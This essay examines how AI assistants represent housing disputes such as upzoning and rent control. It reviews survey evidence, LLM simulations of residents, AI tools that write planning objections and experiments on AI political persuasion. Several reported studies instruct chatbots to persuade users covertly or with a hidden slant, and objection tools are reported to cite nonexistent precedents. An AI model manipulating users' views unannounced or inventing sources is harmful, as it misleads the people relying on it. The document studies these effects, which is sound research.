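To audit these explanations, researchers could ask an assistant matched questions about why people support and oppose a policy, then classify each reason in the answers as an argument, interest, prejudice, ignorance or fear. They could compare the results with surveys of people on each side. Establishing people's true motives would be hard, since people describe their own motives kindly and their opponents' harshly. Researchers could avoid some of that difficulty by checking only whether the model applies the same standard of evidence before attributing a bad motive to either side.

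## Housing policy as a worked case

Researchers have asked the people involved in housing disputes what they want and why, which makes an assistant's account of those disputes easier to check. The two questions here are whether a city should upzone areas of single-family houses and whether it should cap rents. Both have more than two sides. A homeowner and a tenants' group may oppose the same apartment building for very different reasons, and the tenants' group may want a rent cap that the homeowner would vote against.

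### Three views of upzoning

Supporters of building argue that cities' laws have made homes scarce. *The Folk Economics of Housing* (Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, 2025) cites research showing that zoning reserves 84% of residential land in the typical Californian city or suburb for single-family houses. A family that would happily live in a small flat can't find one on that land, so it competes for the homes that remain. When a region adds jobs faster than homes, the poorest households lose that competition.

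Some of the supporters' arguments do not depend on rents. One is that an owner should be free to build a duplex on her own land. Another is that the people a zoning rule keeps out have no vote in the city that made it. Many supporters also care that local zoning often began as a means of racial exclusion, a history Grossmann (2026) notes in *Can housing policy overcome lousy folk economic thinking?*, an interview with the law professor Christopher Elmendorf.

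Homeowners who object to new housing argue that their street gets the noise, the blocked road and the competition for parking, while the benefits spread across the region. Elmendorf, who favours more building, told Grossmann that these annoyances are real and that people dislike buildings of a different scale because they are attached to their neighbourhood as it is. An objector can add that she chose her street under rules the city now wants to change, and that a local council is more likely than a state legislature to know which sewers back up in heavy rain. She can accept that the region needs more homes and still want them near stations and along commercial streets, where owners and renters support dense housing about equally.

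Tenants' groups fear instead that upzoning will force tenants out. It can make the land under an old, cheap building worth more to a developer than the building itself. The owner then sells, and the tenants cannot afford the apartments that replace their homes. Even a building on an empty lot may attract richer residents and shops, leading nearby landlords to raise rents. Because lower rents in ten years would not help a tenant who has to move now, some groups want cities to keep sites off the market and reserve them for social housing with capped rents. Tenants who take this view have no house value to protect, and they may welcome a large apartment building if its rents are low enough.

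### The case for and against a rent cap

People who support rent caps argue that a home is unlike most purchases because it is so hard to leave. A tenant who moves may lose her child's school, her neighbours and a short commute. Her landlord knows this when the lease ends and can charge her more than a new tenant would pay. A cap gives her some of the security that an owner with a fixed-rate mortgage has. It also takes effect at once, whereas new homes take years to build. These arguments hold even if a cap does not lower the city's average rent, and many supporters would not claim that it does.

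Opponents reply that a cap helps existing tenants at the expense of those who arrive later. If landlords cannot raise rents, they have reason to sell to owner-occupiers or spend less on repairs, and builders who expect a cap have reason to build elsewhere. A cap also benefits a well-paid tenant as much as a poor one. Opponents who want to protect poor tenants may prefer to give them money from general taxation, so that everyone shares the cost.

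The public and economists are far apart on rent control. In *What State Housing Policies Do Voters Want?*, Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija (2024) surveyed about 5,000 urban and suburban Americans and found that more than 85% supported it. In a separate survey of economists the same year, only 2% agreed that a cap on rents in large apartment buildings would make middle-income Americans better off, and 74% disagreed. But the two groups were answering slightly different questions. An economist can doubt that a cap helps middle-income people overall and still agree that it protects tenants who already have leases.

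### Which disagreements research can settle

| Disagreement | Type | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a large increase in supply lower rents across a region? | Evidence | Several studies find that it does |
| Does new building raise rents on nearby streets? | Evidence | Usually not, with exceptions in poor areas |
| Do rent caps help tenants stay in their homes? | Evidence | They did in San Francisco |
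| Do rent caps reduce the supply of rented homes? | Evidence | They did in San Francisco, but the design of the cap matters |
| Should residents, the city or the state decide what gets built? | Values | Research can only show what each would decide |
| How much should current residents count against future ones? | Values | Research can only show what each group gains or loses |

The effect of supply on rents is hard to measure because developers prefer to build where rents are rising, so a simple comparison makes the new buildings look like the cause of the high rents. Researchers avoid this problem by studying increases in building that were unrelated to demand. Andreas Mense, whose work Elmendorf and colleagues cite, used the effects of weather on construction in Germany. He found that a 1% increase in the flow of new homes lowered average rents by 0.2%, with similar effects on cheap and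 expensive housing.

The most striking result comes from Auckland, New Zealand, which allowed denser housing across much of the city. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy estimated that rents ended up 20% to 30% lower than they would have been without the reform. He compared Auckland with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other places meant to approximate the city without the reform, so the estimate depends on how good that approximation is. Rents could also still have risen over the period, only by less than they otherwise would have. A broad upzoning in São Paulo had a much smaller effect, with 1.4% more construction and rents 0.4% to 0.9% lower.

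Expensive new flats can help people who never live in them, because those who move in leave other homes behind, and the people who take those homes leave others. Elmendorf told Grossmann that within a couple of years, after about five rounds of moves, many of the people who benefit have middle or low incomes.

Tenants' groups are mainly concerned with the streets around a new building, where more homes should lower rents but a more attractive area should raise them. Most studies of the places where developers choose to build find no increase in nearby rents, according to Elmendorf and colleagues. The exceptions come from poor neighbourhoods with run-down housing, where new development has made the area more attractive and raised nearby prices. Tenants in those neighbourhoods have the most reason to fear displacement, so a chatbot that simply calls their fear a myth is wrong. Studies of nearby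 rents also leave out people whose own building a developer knocked down.

The best-known research on rent caps, by Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian, studies a 1994 ballot measure that extended rent control in San Francisco to small apartment buildings built before 1980. Tenants in those buildings became more likely to stay in their homes, but their landlords cut the supply of rented housing by 15%, mostly by selling to owner-occupiers and redeveloping, which probably pushed up rents elsewhere in the city. Both sides can therefore cite the study. Its results may not apply to every cap, because some laws limit conversions and many exempt new buildings, as California's 2019 law does for homes less than 15 years old.

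Elmendorf and colleagues openly favour more housing supply, and the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, helped fund their surveys. This gives readers some reason to check their summary of the research against others, but the funding does not change what happened to rents in Auckland.

### Which disagreements depend on values

Better studies would not end the argument over local control, because the two sides can agree about what happened and still disagree about who should have decided. When France merged small municipalities into larger planning units, construction increased. A supporter of building will take this as proof that small councils block too much, while a homeowner may see it as proof that distant councils ignore the people who live with the results.

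The other main disagreement is about who should bear the burden of housing demand. Under current zoning, most of it falls on people who cannot find a home. Upzoning shifts some of it to people who like their street as it is, and possibly to tenants in old buildings. A rent cap shifts some of it from current tenants to landlords and later arrivals. Researchers can estimate how much each group gains or loses, but a city still has to choose between, for example, one family's chance to move in and another's wish to stay.

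Elmendorf told Grossmann that the benefits of better housing policy may take 10 to 30 years to appear, so someone who cares most about today's tenants can accept all the evidence on supply and still put protecting them first. She could also support both policies, allowing more building on most streets while limiting the demolition of cheap rented homes.

### What is known about people's motives

It would be wrong for an assistant to say that homeowners in general want to keep prices high. Elmendorf and colleagues found that more than 55% of homeowners wanted prices and rents in their city to be lower, as did 85% of renters, though some owners may have wanted to avoid sounding greedy, and the question was about the whole city, not the respondent's own house. Owners were also more willing than renters to have their state allow market-rate homes (those sold or let at whatever price they can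 fetch) on open land. Money is still the usual explanation for homeowners' opposition to development. The economist William Fischel argued that homeowners oppose development that might lower their home's value because so much of their wealth is in that one asset. This "homevoter" theory is plausible, and homeowners do attend public meetings about new buildings more than renters do.

There is evidence that attachment to place helps explain opposition to new housing. In research with David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, Elmendorf found that people's views on new apartment buildings were more closely related to their taste in buildings than to their racial attitudes. People also objected more to a five-storey office building in their neighbourhood than to an apartment building of the same height, even though an office brings no new residents, which suggests that taste is not just an excuse for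 prejudice. Racial attitudes were connected with opposition to apartments, but not strongly. An assistant's account of this opposition is therefore incomplete if it omits prejudice, but making prejudice the main explanation goes beyond the evidence.

Distrust of developers can also change people's minds about a plan. *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija, 2024) cites an experiment in Los Angeles in which drawing attention to the developer's profits cut support for a housing project by 20 percentage points. Profits don't affect a building's height or noise, so this looks like a judgement about fairness. That judgement may be reasonable. Elmendorf pointed out to Grossmann that city councils often have wide discretion over what gets built, which invites corruption, and that courts occasionally convict developers of bribery.

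Renters can have an ordinary economic interest in opposing new housing. Nall and colleagues also cite work by Michael Hankinson, who found that renters resisted market-rate building near their homes because they expected it to raise local rents. An account that attributes opposition to apartments only to homeowners leaves this out.

### Doubt that new homes lower prices

Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija ran three surveys of urban and suburban Americans between March 2022 and May 2023. They asked people to imagine that looser rules or better building technology increased the number of homes in their region by an extra 10% over five years, and to predict the effect on the prices and rents of existing homes. Only a quarter to a third thought prices or rents would fall, while a third to a half thought they would rise. Owners and renters gave similar answers, so self-interest does not seem to explain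 why so few expected a fall.

The same people reasoned differently about other markets. Between 50% and 60% gave the standard economic answer about the effects of better fertiliser on grain prices, free trade on consumer goods and training programmes on plumbers' wages, and 85% correctly answered how a shortage of new cars affects used car prices. A new car shortage had just happened during the pandemic, whereas few people have ever seen their region's housing stock jump by 10%.

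Elmendorf and colleagues concluded that doubt about housing supply is closer to a non-attitude, an opinion someone makes up on the spot because a survey asks for one, than to a conviction. The *Online Appendix for “The Folk Economics of Housing”* (2025) reports how often people who took more than one of the surveys gave matching answers. Their predictions about housing matched between surveys only 40% of the time, while random guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. Their statements of party and ideology matched at least 75% of the time.

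The 40% figure probably overstates how inconsistent people are, because the wording of the housing question changed between surveys. The third survey allowed a fairer test because it repeated a question near the end. Answers on regional housing supply matched about 64% of the time, compared with 77% for other markets, so people were not simply guessing. Some also held the doubt firmly. In that survey, 60% to 70% of the more confident respondents predicted higher prices or rents, compared with about 40% of the less confident.

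Respondents were more consistent about whom they blamed. They could name up to three of eleven groups as responsible for high housing costs, and they named developers and landlords most often. Of those who took both the second and third surveys, 87.3% blamed at least one of the same groups again, compared with the 66% expected if they had picked three groups at random each time. People who blamed developers or landlords were especially likely to do so again, while choices of groups blamed less often, such as environmentalists, were closer to random.

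It would be easy for an assistant to conclude that people oppose apartments because they do not understand supply and demand. The surveys do not support this. Among people with an interest in lower prices, the correlation between their predictions and their views on policy was between about 0 and 0.2, which means that the predictions explained at most 4% of the variation. Many people who expect new homes to raise prices must therefore support building anyway, and many who expect prices to fall must oppose it. Organised groups are different. Their doubt is a developed argument about land values and displacement, so an assistant should present it as an argument and answer it with evidence. (The public's doubt can also change, since a short video made many people more confident in supply.)

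### A poor answer and a better one

Both answers below are constructed illustrations. No chatbot wrote them as part of a test. The question is whether a city should allow apartment buildings on streets zoned for single houses. The poor answer reads:

> Yes. Research shows that building more homes makes housing affordable, and most experts support ending exclusionary zoning. Ending it would create diverse neighbourhoods where teachers and nurses can afford to live. Some homeowners worry about traffic and neighbourhood character, and many want to protect their property values. Others don't realise that new supply lowers rents. Cities can address these fears through education and community engagement.

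This answer might well pass a test that only checks whether both sides appear. It mentions opponents in three of its six sentences, but it never gives a reason they might be right.

| Words in the poor answer | What they omit or distort |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | The choice depends partly on values, which the user has not mentioned |
| "makes housing affordable" | Studies find lower rents than there would otherwise have been, which may still be too high for many people |
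| "exclusionary zoning" | Only one side uses this term |
| "Some homeowners worry" | The answer gives their feelings and leaves out their arguments, and it omits tenants' groups entirely |
| "want to protect their property values" | Most homeowners in the surveys said they wanted lower prices |
| "don't realise" | Doubt about supply barely predicts what people think of building |
| "education" | Information cannot settle who should decide or who should bear the change |

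A better answer to the same question might read:

> That depends partly on evidence and partly on what you want your city to protect. People who favour the change argue that single-house zoning shuts out anyone who can't afford a whole house. More homes across a region tend to hold rents down. After Auckland allowed denser building, one study estimated that rents were 20% to 30% lower than they would otherwise have been. A single building on your street would do far less, and the benefits may take years. Homeowners who object argue that their street would have to put up with problems such as noise, lost parking or overloaded sewers, and that the people who live somewhere should have the main say in how it changes. Some tenants' groups object because developers may replace old, cheap flats and because new buildings could push up rents nearby. Most studies find no such rise, but a few have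 found one in poor areas. Rules that protect existing tenants could meet part of this objection. If your main concern is rents across the region, the evidence favours allowing more homes, but it can't settle how much weight to give current residents' wishes. It would help to find out whether the plan covers streets with cheap rented buildings and whether the sewers can cope.

This answer states a clear position on the evidence and leaves the value judgments to the reader. It does not discuss motives, because the user did not ask why people disagree. Its weaknesses are that it omits the property-rights argument for upzoning and the racial history of zoning, takes its only figure from a single study, and is about three times as long as the poor answer. If space were short, the Auckland figure could be cut before any of the three positions.

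### Simulated owners and renters

It is unclear whether anyone has systematically audited what chatbots tell users about housing. POLI-SHIFT, the test of loaded wording, does not cover housing. The most careful related study, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, July 2026), instead tests whether models can stand in for residents in a survey. It compared eight open-weight models with 843 Americans who had answered questions about a proposed affordable-housing project.

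Respondents rated their support on a four-point scale for a project 2 miles from their home and for one an eighth of a mile away. The researchers gave each model a party and a housing status and asked it the same questions. They then measured how much more the shorter distance put off owners than renters. For each respondent,

*D* = (support at ⅛ mile) − (support at 2 miles)

and for each party,

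*Δ* = ½ × (average *D* of owners with a mortgage + average *D* of outright owners) − average *D* of renters

A negative *Δ* means that support fell more among owners. The overall result, *θ*, is the average of *Δ* over Democrats, Republicans and independents.

| Group | Survey respondents | Qwen 2.5 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.194 | −0.181 | −0.206 |
| Republicans | −0.335 | −0.044 | −0.069 |
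| Independents | −0.326 | −0.500 | −0.175 |
| Average (*θ*) | −0.285 | −0.242 | −0.150 |

Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to the human average and was the only model that met the researchers' standard for a match. But this was partly because two errors cancelled out. It almost erased the difference between Republican owners and renters, and it exaggerated the difference among independents. A planner who saw only the average would think the model represented homeowners accurately, when it was badly wrong about two of the three political groups. In Llama 3.1 8B's answers, renters objected to the nearby project more than owners did, and Mistral 7B's answers favored having the project closer.

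The simulated people were also too alike. In a typical group, Qwen's answers had about a tenth of the variance found among real people. For at least half of the groups and questions, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer every time. If a chatbot's description of "homeowners" has the same fault, it will describe one typical opponent to the resident and hide the range of views among her neighbours.

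Qwen's result also depended on the order of the questions. Its *θ* was about −0.06 when the nearby project came first and −0.43 when it came second, while the order made no clear difference to people's answers. Asking three of the models to explain themselves before answering changed 21% to 35% of their answers. All eight models are small and none is recent, so current assistants may well do better. The study is still a good reason to check a model's account of what owners or renters think against a survey before accepting it.

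### Local tests of chatbots

There is much less evidence about the answers users actually get. In early 2026 the Santa Barbara news site Noozhawk published an opinion piece by two critics of rent control, who had asked Claude whether rent control had "proven to be an effective policy to drive rental pricing down". Claude replied that most economists consider it ineffective or counterproductive for that purpose, but that it has real value in helping tenants stay in their homes. The answer was mostly sound, but it applied the San Francisco study's 15% fall in supply to the city's whole rental market. The study found that fall only among the buildings that came under rent control.

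The critics limited what Claude could say by asking about average rents, when the main argument for a cap is security for tenants. They also asked ChatGPT for the three most important policies to make housing more affordable, and took the absence of rent control from its answer as evidence that the case for rent control is weak. But a list of three leaves out most policies, and a model's ranking is not evidence about what a policy does. The piece quotes only one answer from each chatbot, so it cannot show how either usually treats rent control.

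48 Hills' *What the new AI says about the Yimby movement and agenda* describes a test from the opposite side. The editor of this San Francisco news site is a critic of the "Yimby" (yes in my backyard) movement, which campaigns for more building, and his son asked an early OpenAI chatbot for an argument about the movement's problems. The answer included real objections from tenants' groups, such as displacement and the high price of new flats. It also called the movement "inherently racist" and a way to promote development through gentrification. No supporter would accept that description, so the answer fails the ideological Turing test badly. The editor approved of the argument but noted that the chatbot could also argue the exact opposite.

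### Tools that write planning objections

In the UK, companies already sell AI tools to people who want to stop a development. One tool, Objector, analyses a planning application and ranks the possible grounds for objection by their likely impact. Pinsent Masons' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections* reports that a user can then pay £45 for a set of letters, reports, videos and speeches. According to eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Digital Nimbyism* (2025), Objector's founders want to "level the playing field" for residents, who would otherwise need expertise or an expensive lawyer. The argument is fair, since developers can afford professional help.

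The tools are deliberately one-sided, and their users know it. Accuracy is a more serious problem. eWeek, summarising a report in The Guardian, reports a planning lawyer's warning that AI-written objections often cite legal precedents that do not exist. Planning Portal's *Planning news 13 November 2025* (2025) also mentions invented appeal decisions. Objector says it reduces such errors by having two AI systems check each other. Iain Gilbey, a planning expert at Pinsent Masons, wants councils to accept objections only if they declare whether AI helped write them.

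These tools may also hide people's motives. Councils can consider only certain planning grounds, and Planning Signal's letter-writing tool warns users that councils usually disregard objections based only on property values or the loss of a private view. A homeowner who is mainly worried about the value of her house therefore has good reason to let the software find her a different argument. That argument may be valid, but planning officers can't tell from it why she objects. *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, an essay on the blog longwall, similarly argues that AI makes it harder for officers to see what people are really worried about. It adds that repetition should not affect decisions, because officers give an issue the same weight whether one person raises it or dozens do.

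The extra work is harder to avoid. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales, though these are not specifically about planning. In June 2026 the government announced two AI tools to speed up the processing of planning applications in England, as *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (Eichler, 2026) reports. John Myers of the pro-building Yimby Alliance, whom eWeek also quotes, predicts that some people will use AI to build and others will use it to block building.

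Researchers have used public comments to find arguments that language models leave out. These comments will become a less reliable record of what people think if many residents use software to choose their arguments. AI-written objections used to train or test a model would mostly show which arguments another model predicted a council would accept.

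## What one-sided answers do to users' opinions

If a chatbot gives the resident only the case against apartments, she may turn against them or keep her old view. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,992 Americans discussed housing and zoning with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had instructions to change their minds using either facts or emotional appeals. The model argued for denser housing with people who rated their support for it in their neighbourhood below 40 out of 100, and against it with people who rated their support above 60. For everyone in between, the researchers chose the direction at random.

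Participants answered five questions before and after the conversation. Four used scales from 0 to 100 and covered support for denser housing nearby, support for zoning reform, the choice between preserving neighbourhoods and building, and the choice between slower, affordable construction and faster, more expansive construction. In the fifth, they chose which of two non-profits should receive $100: Right to the City, which works to prevent gentrification, or Smart Growth America, which promotes zoning reform. The researchers scored this choice as 0 or 100, reversed scores where necessary so that a higher number always meant agreement with the model, and averaged all five. Switching non-profits therefore moved a participant's average by 20 points, as much as moving 25 points on each of the other four questions.

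The donation is a useful check because people may be more willing to tick a box to please a researcher than to redirect money. But it is a crude measure of views on zoning, since someone can want both more homes and less gentrification.

Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants who read it ended up 1.8 points further from the model's position than those who did not.

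Orchinik and Rand then repeated the test with 1,216 people and xAI's Grok 4.5. Each person discussed one of 15 questions from a long-running US election survey, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. The general warning reduced the change in attitudes by 3.2 points. A longer version that also disclosed which side the model would argue reduced it by 3.5 points. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the difference between them is negligible, so telling people the side in advance seems to have added little.

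To combine the two studies, the researchers calculated

reduction = (change without warning − change with warning) ÷ change without warning

for each topic and type of argument, then pooled the results. The warnings cut attitude change by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. In absolute terms the pooled reduction was only about 2 points out of 100, because the attitudes had not moved very far in the first place.

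### Why the raw change is not a measure of persuasion

Participants who saw no warning moved an average of 8.4 points towards the model's side. Some of that shift would have happened even if the model had said nothing useful, so the figure overstates how much the model persuaded them.

Survey answers vary slightly from day to day. Suppose a woman's usual support for denser housing is 55, but she answers 65 on the day of the study. Because her answer is above 60, the study assigns her a model that argues against density. If she returns to 55 when asked again, the study records a 10-point shift toward the model's position, even though the model did not persuade her. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affected most participants because the model nearly always argued against their first answer.

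This problem does not affect the comparison between people who saw a warning and people who did not, because the warning was randomly assigned and drift should be about equal in both groups. Drift could even make the warning look less effective than it was. If unwarned people move 8 points and warned people move 4, the warning appears to reduce persuasion by 50%. But if 2 points in each group are drift, persuasion fell from 6 points to 2, a reduction of 67%. The warning could also look more effective than it was, because participants who read it may have guessed that the researchers hoped they would resist.

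### Eight weeks of covert argument

A cleaner estimate of persuasion needs a comparison group whose chatbot does not argue about the topic at all. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) included one in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited registered voters in three states to use a chatbot they had built, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot was instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The second and third groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, the second group had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view, while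 the first and third groups chatted about autumn.

The researchers estimated how the results would carry over to a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument would have moved the vote by 1 percentage point, indistinguishable from zero, and the single open conversation would have moved it by 21. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The table also includes a smaller experiment on social media that the researchers ran on the same platform before the eight weeks began.

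| What the chatbot did | Comparison | Shift towards its side |
|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly for eight weeks (everyone assigned) | No argument | 0.034 |
| Argued covertly for eight weeks (only the people it reached) | No argument | 0.068 |
| Gave a favourable view of social media once | A balanced view | 0.168 |
| Argued openly about basic income once | A chat about autumn | 0.36 |

The figure for people who heard the argument, about 0.07, is the overall effect (0.034) divided by the increase in the share of people who heard it (0.51). The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

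The effect was small partly because the argument rarely came up, but even people who heard it changed their views much less than those in the open conversation. A passing mention persuades weakly, and the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to raise the topic heard more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but their views didn't change any more than the others' did.

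This result is reassuring about a company that secretly slips politics into unrelated conversations, but less so about the resident, who raises the subject herself and gets an answer entirely about it. The social media experiment is closer to her situation. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable account and others a balanced account of the pros and cons. The favourable account moved opinion about half as far as the open argument about basic income did, and more than half of its effect remained three weeks later. Because the chatbot was instructed to be favourable, this experiment does not show what happens when a chatbot omits arguments without being told to.

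### AI against expert human persuaders

A current AI model that openly argues for a position is more persuasive than a skilled person, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people try to change participants' views on ten British policy questions in online conversations. Other participants discussed the same questions with an AI model or had a non-political chat. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

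| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points out of 100 | AI's extra shift |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. This narrowed the gap in persuasiveness between them and the AI but did not close it. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to about the length of a debater's, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters.

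The AI seems to have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Across the experimental conditions, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether participants felt the AI had made things up. Ordinary assistants also write long answers full of facts, so this finding may well apply to them. A reader who gets fifteen facts in favor of apartments and none against could take the number of facts as a sign that the case is strong.

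In a separate experiment, the AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the policy experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

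AI's advantage over people in political persuasion is recent. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed 25,982 Americans single written messages instead of conversations. A model of average size moved attitudes by 5.8 points, and none of the 24 models did significantly better than human writers.

### Slant that nobody announced

In other experiments, participants saw the chatbot as a source of information and did not know that it had a side. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The researchers chose unfamiliar topics, including multifamily housing. Participants used the chatbot much as the resident would, and 81% began by asking what the topic was.

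On topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, people in both parties who talked with the conservative version became less supportive than those who talked with the neutral one. Their odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about four times as high. The liberal version had no additional effect on these topics, because the neutral one had already moved both parties in a liberal direction. The neutral version may have had a hidden slant, or people may become more supportive of an obscure policy once they learn what it is. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group without a conversation.

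Participants also played the role of a mayor dividing a budget. After talking with the conservative version, Democrats took 5.7 percentage points of the budget from education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who talked with the liberal version took 6.6 points from public safety and gave 5.0 more to education. The two versions used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but the conservative one described the choice more in terms of security and the liberal one more in terms of fairness. A developer who looks only for pushy language would therefore miss the slant.

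*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) reports shifts in voting preferences among people after they asked a digital assistant just one question and got a biased answer.

All these chatbots had a slant by design. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's ordinary lean has the same effect. The study first measured the positions of 43 models on different issues. Then 1,523 Americans discussed proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes with models that leaned left or right on that topic. Some models had hidden instructions to argue their side, while others only had to stay on the subject and behave naturally. After three minutes, participants said whether they supported the proposal.

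Models given the instructions moved people towards their side by 10.6 percentage points more than models without them. Without instructions, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, which is close to zero. The margin of error allows for a shift of roughly 1.5 points towards the model's side, but it rules out one of roughly 4 points, the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as meaningful.

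This is the best evidence that everyday use does not change many minds, but the models may not have slanted these conversations much. Only 50% of the conversations without instructions ended on the side where the researchers had placed the model, compared with 60% of those with instructions, and chance alone would give 50%. The models had shown a lean when they answered survey questions as if they were voters, but they may have shown little of it when they discussed a proposal with a real person. If so, the experiment does not show that slanted conversations are harmless.

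Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, found that AI-written summaries shifted readers' opinions even when the model was not told to persuade. In their study, 1,912 Americans read factually accurate accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968, then gave their opinions on related issues such as strikes. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia's. Readers of summaries written with a deliberate liberal slant averaged 3.67, so relative to Wikipedia, the default summaries had about half the effect of the slanted ones.

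A difference of 0.1 is small and comes from two events and one older model, and Wikipedia is an imperfect neutral baseline. The result is still hard to dismiss, because an assistant that leaves out one side is also choosing which accurate facts to include.

### What applies to an ordinary assistant

A model instructed to persuade chooses every argument for its effect, answers objections and keeps returning to its point. An assistant that omits a side by default usually has no such aim. If the resident asks what opponents of apartments would say, it will probably tell her, whereas a persuader would give her the opponents' reasons only to rebut them. The shifts of 10 to 21 points therefore indicate what a company or campaign could do on purpose, but they are a poor guide to the effect of an accidental omission.

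The experiments also differ from ordinary use in which side the chatbot takes. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments and the one on basic income, it usually argued against the user's view. In most of the others, the researchers chose its side without regard to what the user thought. Ordinary assistants tend to lean towards the politics that a user signals, so an omission will more often confirm an opinion than reverse it. Fisher and colleagues found some evidence that confirmation has an effect too. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked with the liberal version of the chatbot became less supportive than Democrats who talked with the neutral one. Republicans who talked with the conservative version did not become more supportive than Republicans who talked with the neutral one, perhaps because they already agreed.

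Participants responded to the number of claims, rarely noticed false ones and took up whichever considerations the chatbot emphasised. These reactions don't depend on the model having a goal, so they can also occur with ordinary answers. Together with the small or absent effects of unprompted models, this suggests that one ordinary one-sided answer moves opinion by a point or two at most. That is a rough judgement, because none of these studies compared the effects of a real answer that omitted a side with those of the same answer with the missing arguments restored. A shift of that size would barely matter to one resident, but it could decide a close local vote if the same assistant gave the same one-sided answer to thousands of people.

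### How far warnings protect people

A short warning is easy to add, and in Orchinik and Rand's experiments it did not significantly lower people's overall trust in AI. But participants read it once, just before a conversation that was in fact meant to persuade them. People who see the same warning every day may stop reading it.

Other studies are less encouraging. An abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* describes an experiment where an AI assistant suggested biased text while people wrote. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, most did not notice the bias, and a warning before or after the task made no difference. Bias may be harder to guard against when writing than when reading, because people who accept a suggestion have put the argument into their own text. In Fisher and colleagues' study, 54% of the people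 who talked with a partisan version recognised that it was biased, yet they moved about as much as those who did not, though the sample was too small to settle whether recognising bias protects people. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected, but only on some measures.

Warnings can also make accurate information less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions after the researchers told them it was politically biased. A general warning gives readers a reason to doubt everything in an answer, including the parts that are right. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that their result may not hold when a model is correcting factual beliefs, and want future work to make people more discerning instead of merely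 more sceptical.

A warning that arguments may be missing is also limited because it doesn't identify them. Someone who asks about zoning can discount a favourable account of apartments by half and still not know that the street's sewer is a problem.

### Changing an opinion and worsening a judgement

A change of opinion is not harmful in itself. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, more than open argument moved views on basic income in their own study. A chatbot is rightly one-sided when it talks someone out of a conspiracy theory. Similarly, a resident who thinks adding homes across a region raises rents would probably hold a more accurate belief after reading only the case for building. But she might also wrongly conclude that tenants in old, cheap buildings have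 nothing to fear.

Most of these experiments cannot show whether people's opinions improved or deteriorated, because they recorded only where people ended up on an attitude scale. Aldahoul and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a model arguing the liberal or the conservative side of a proposal, and both kinds of model moved people towards their side. If one side of a proposal had the better case, only one of those shifts was towards it, so the models' success must have depended on more than the merits. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, which leads to the same conclusion.

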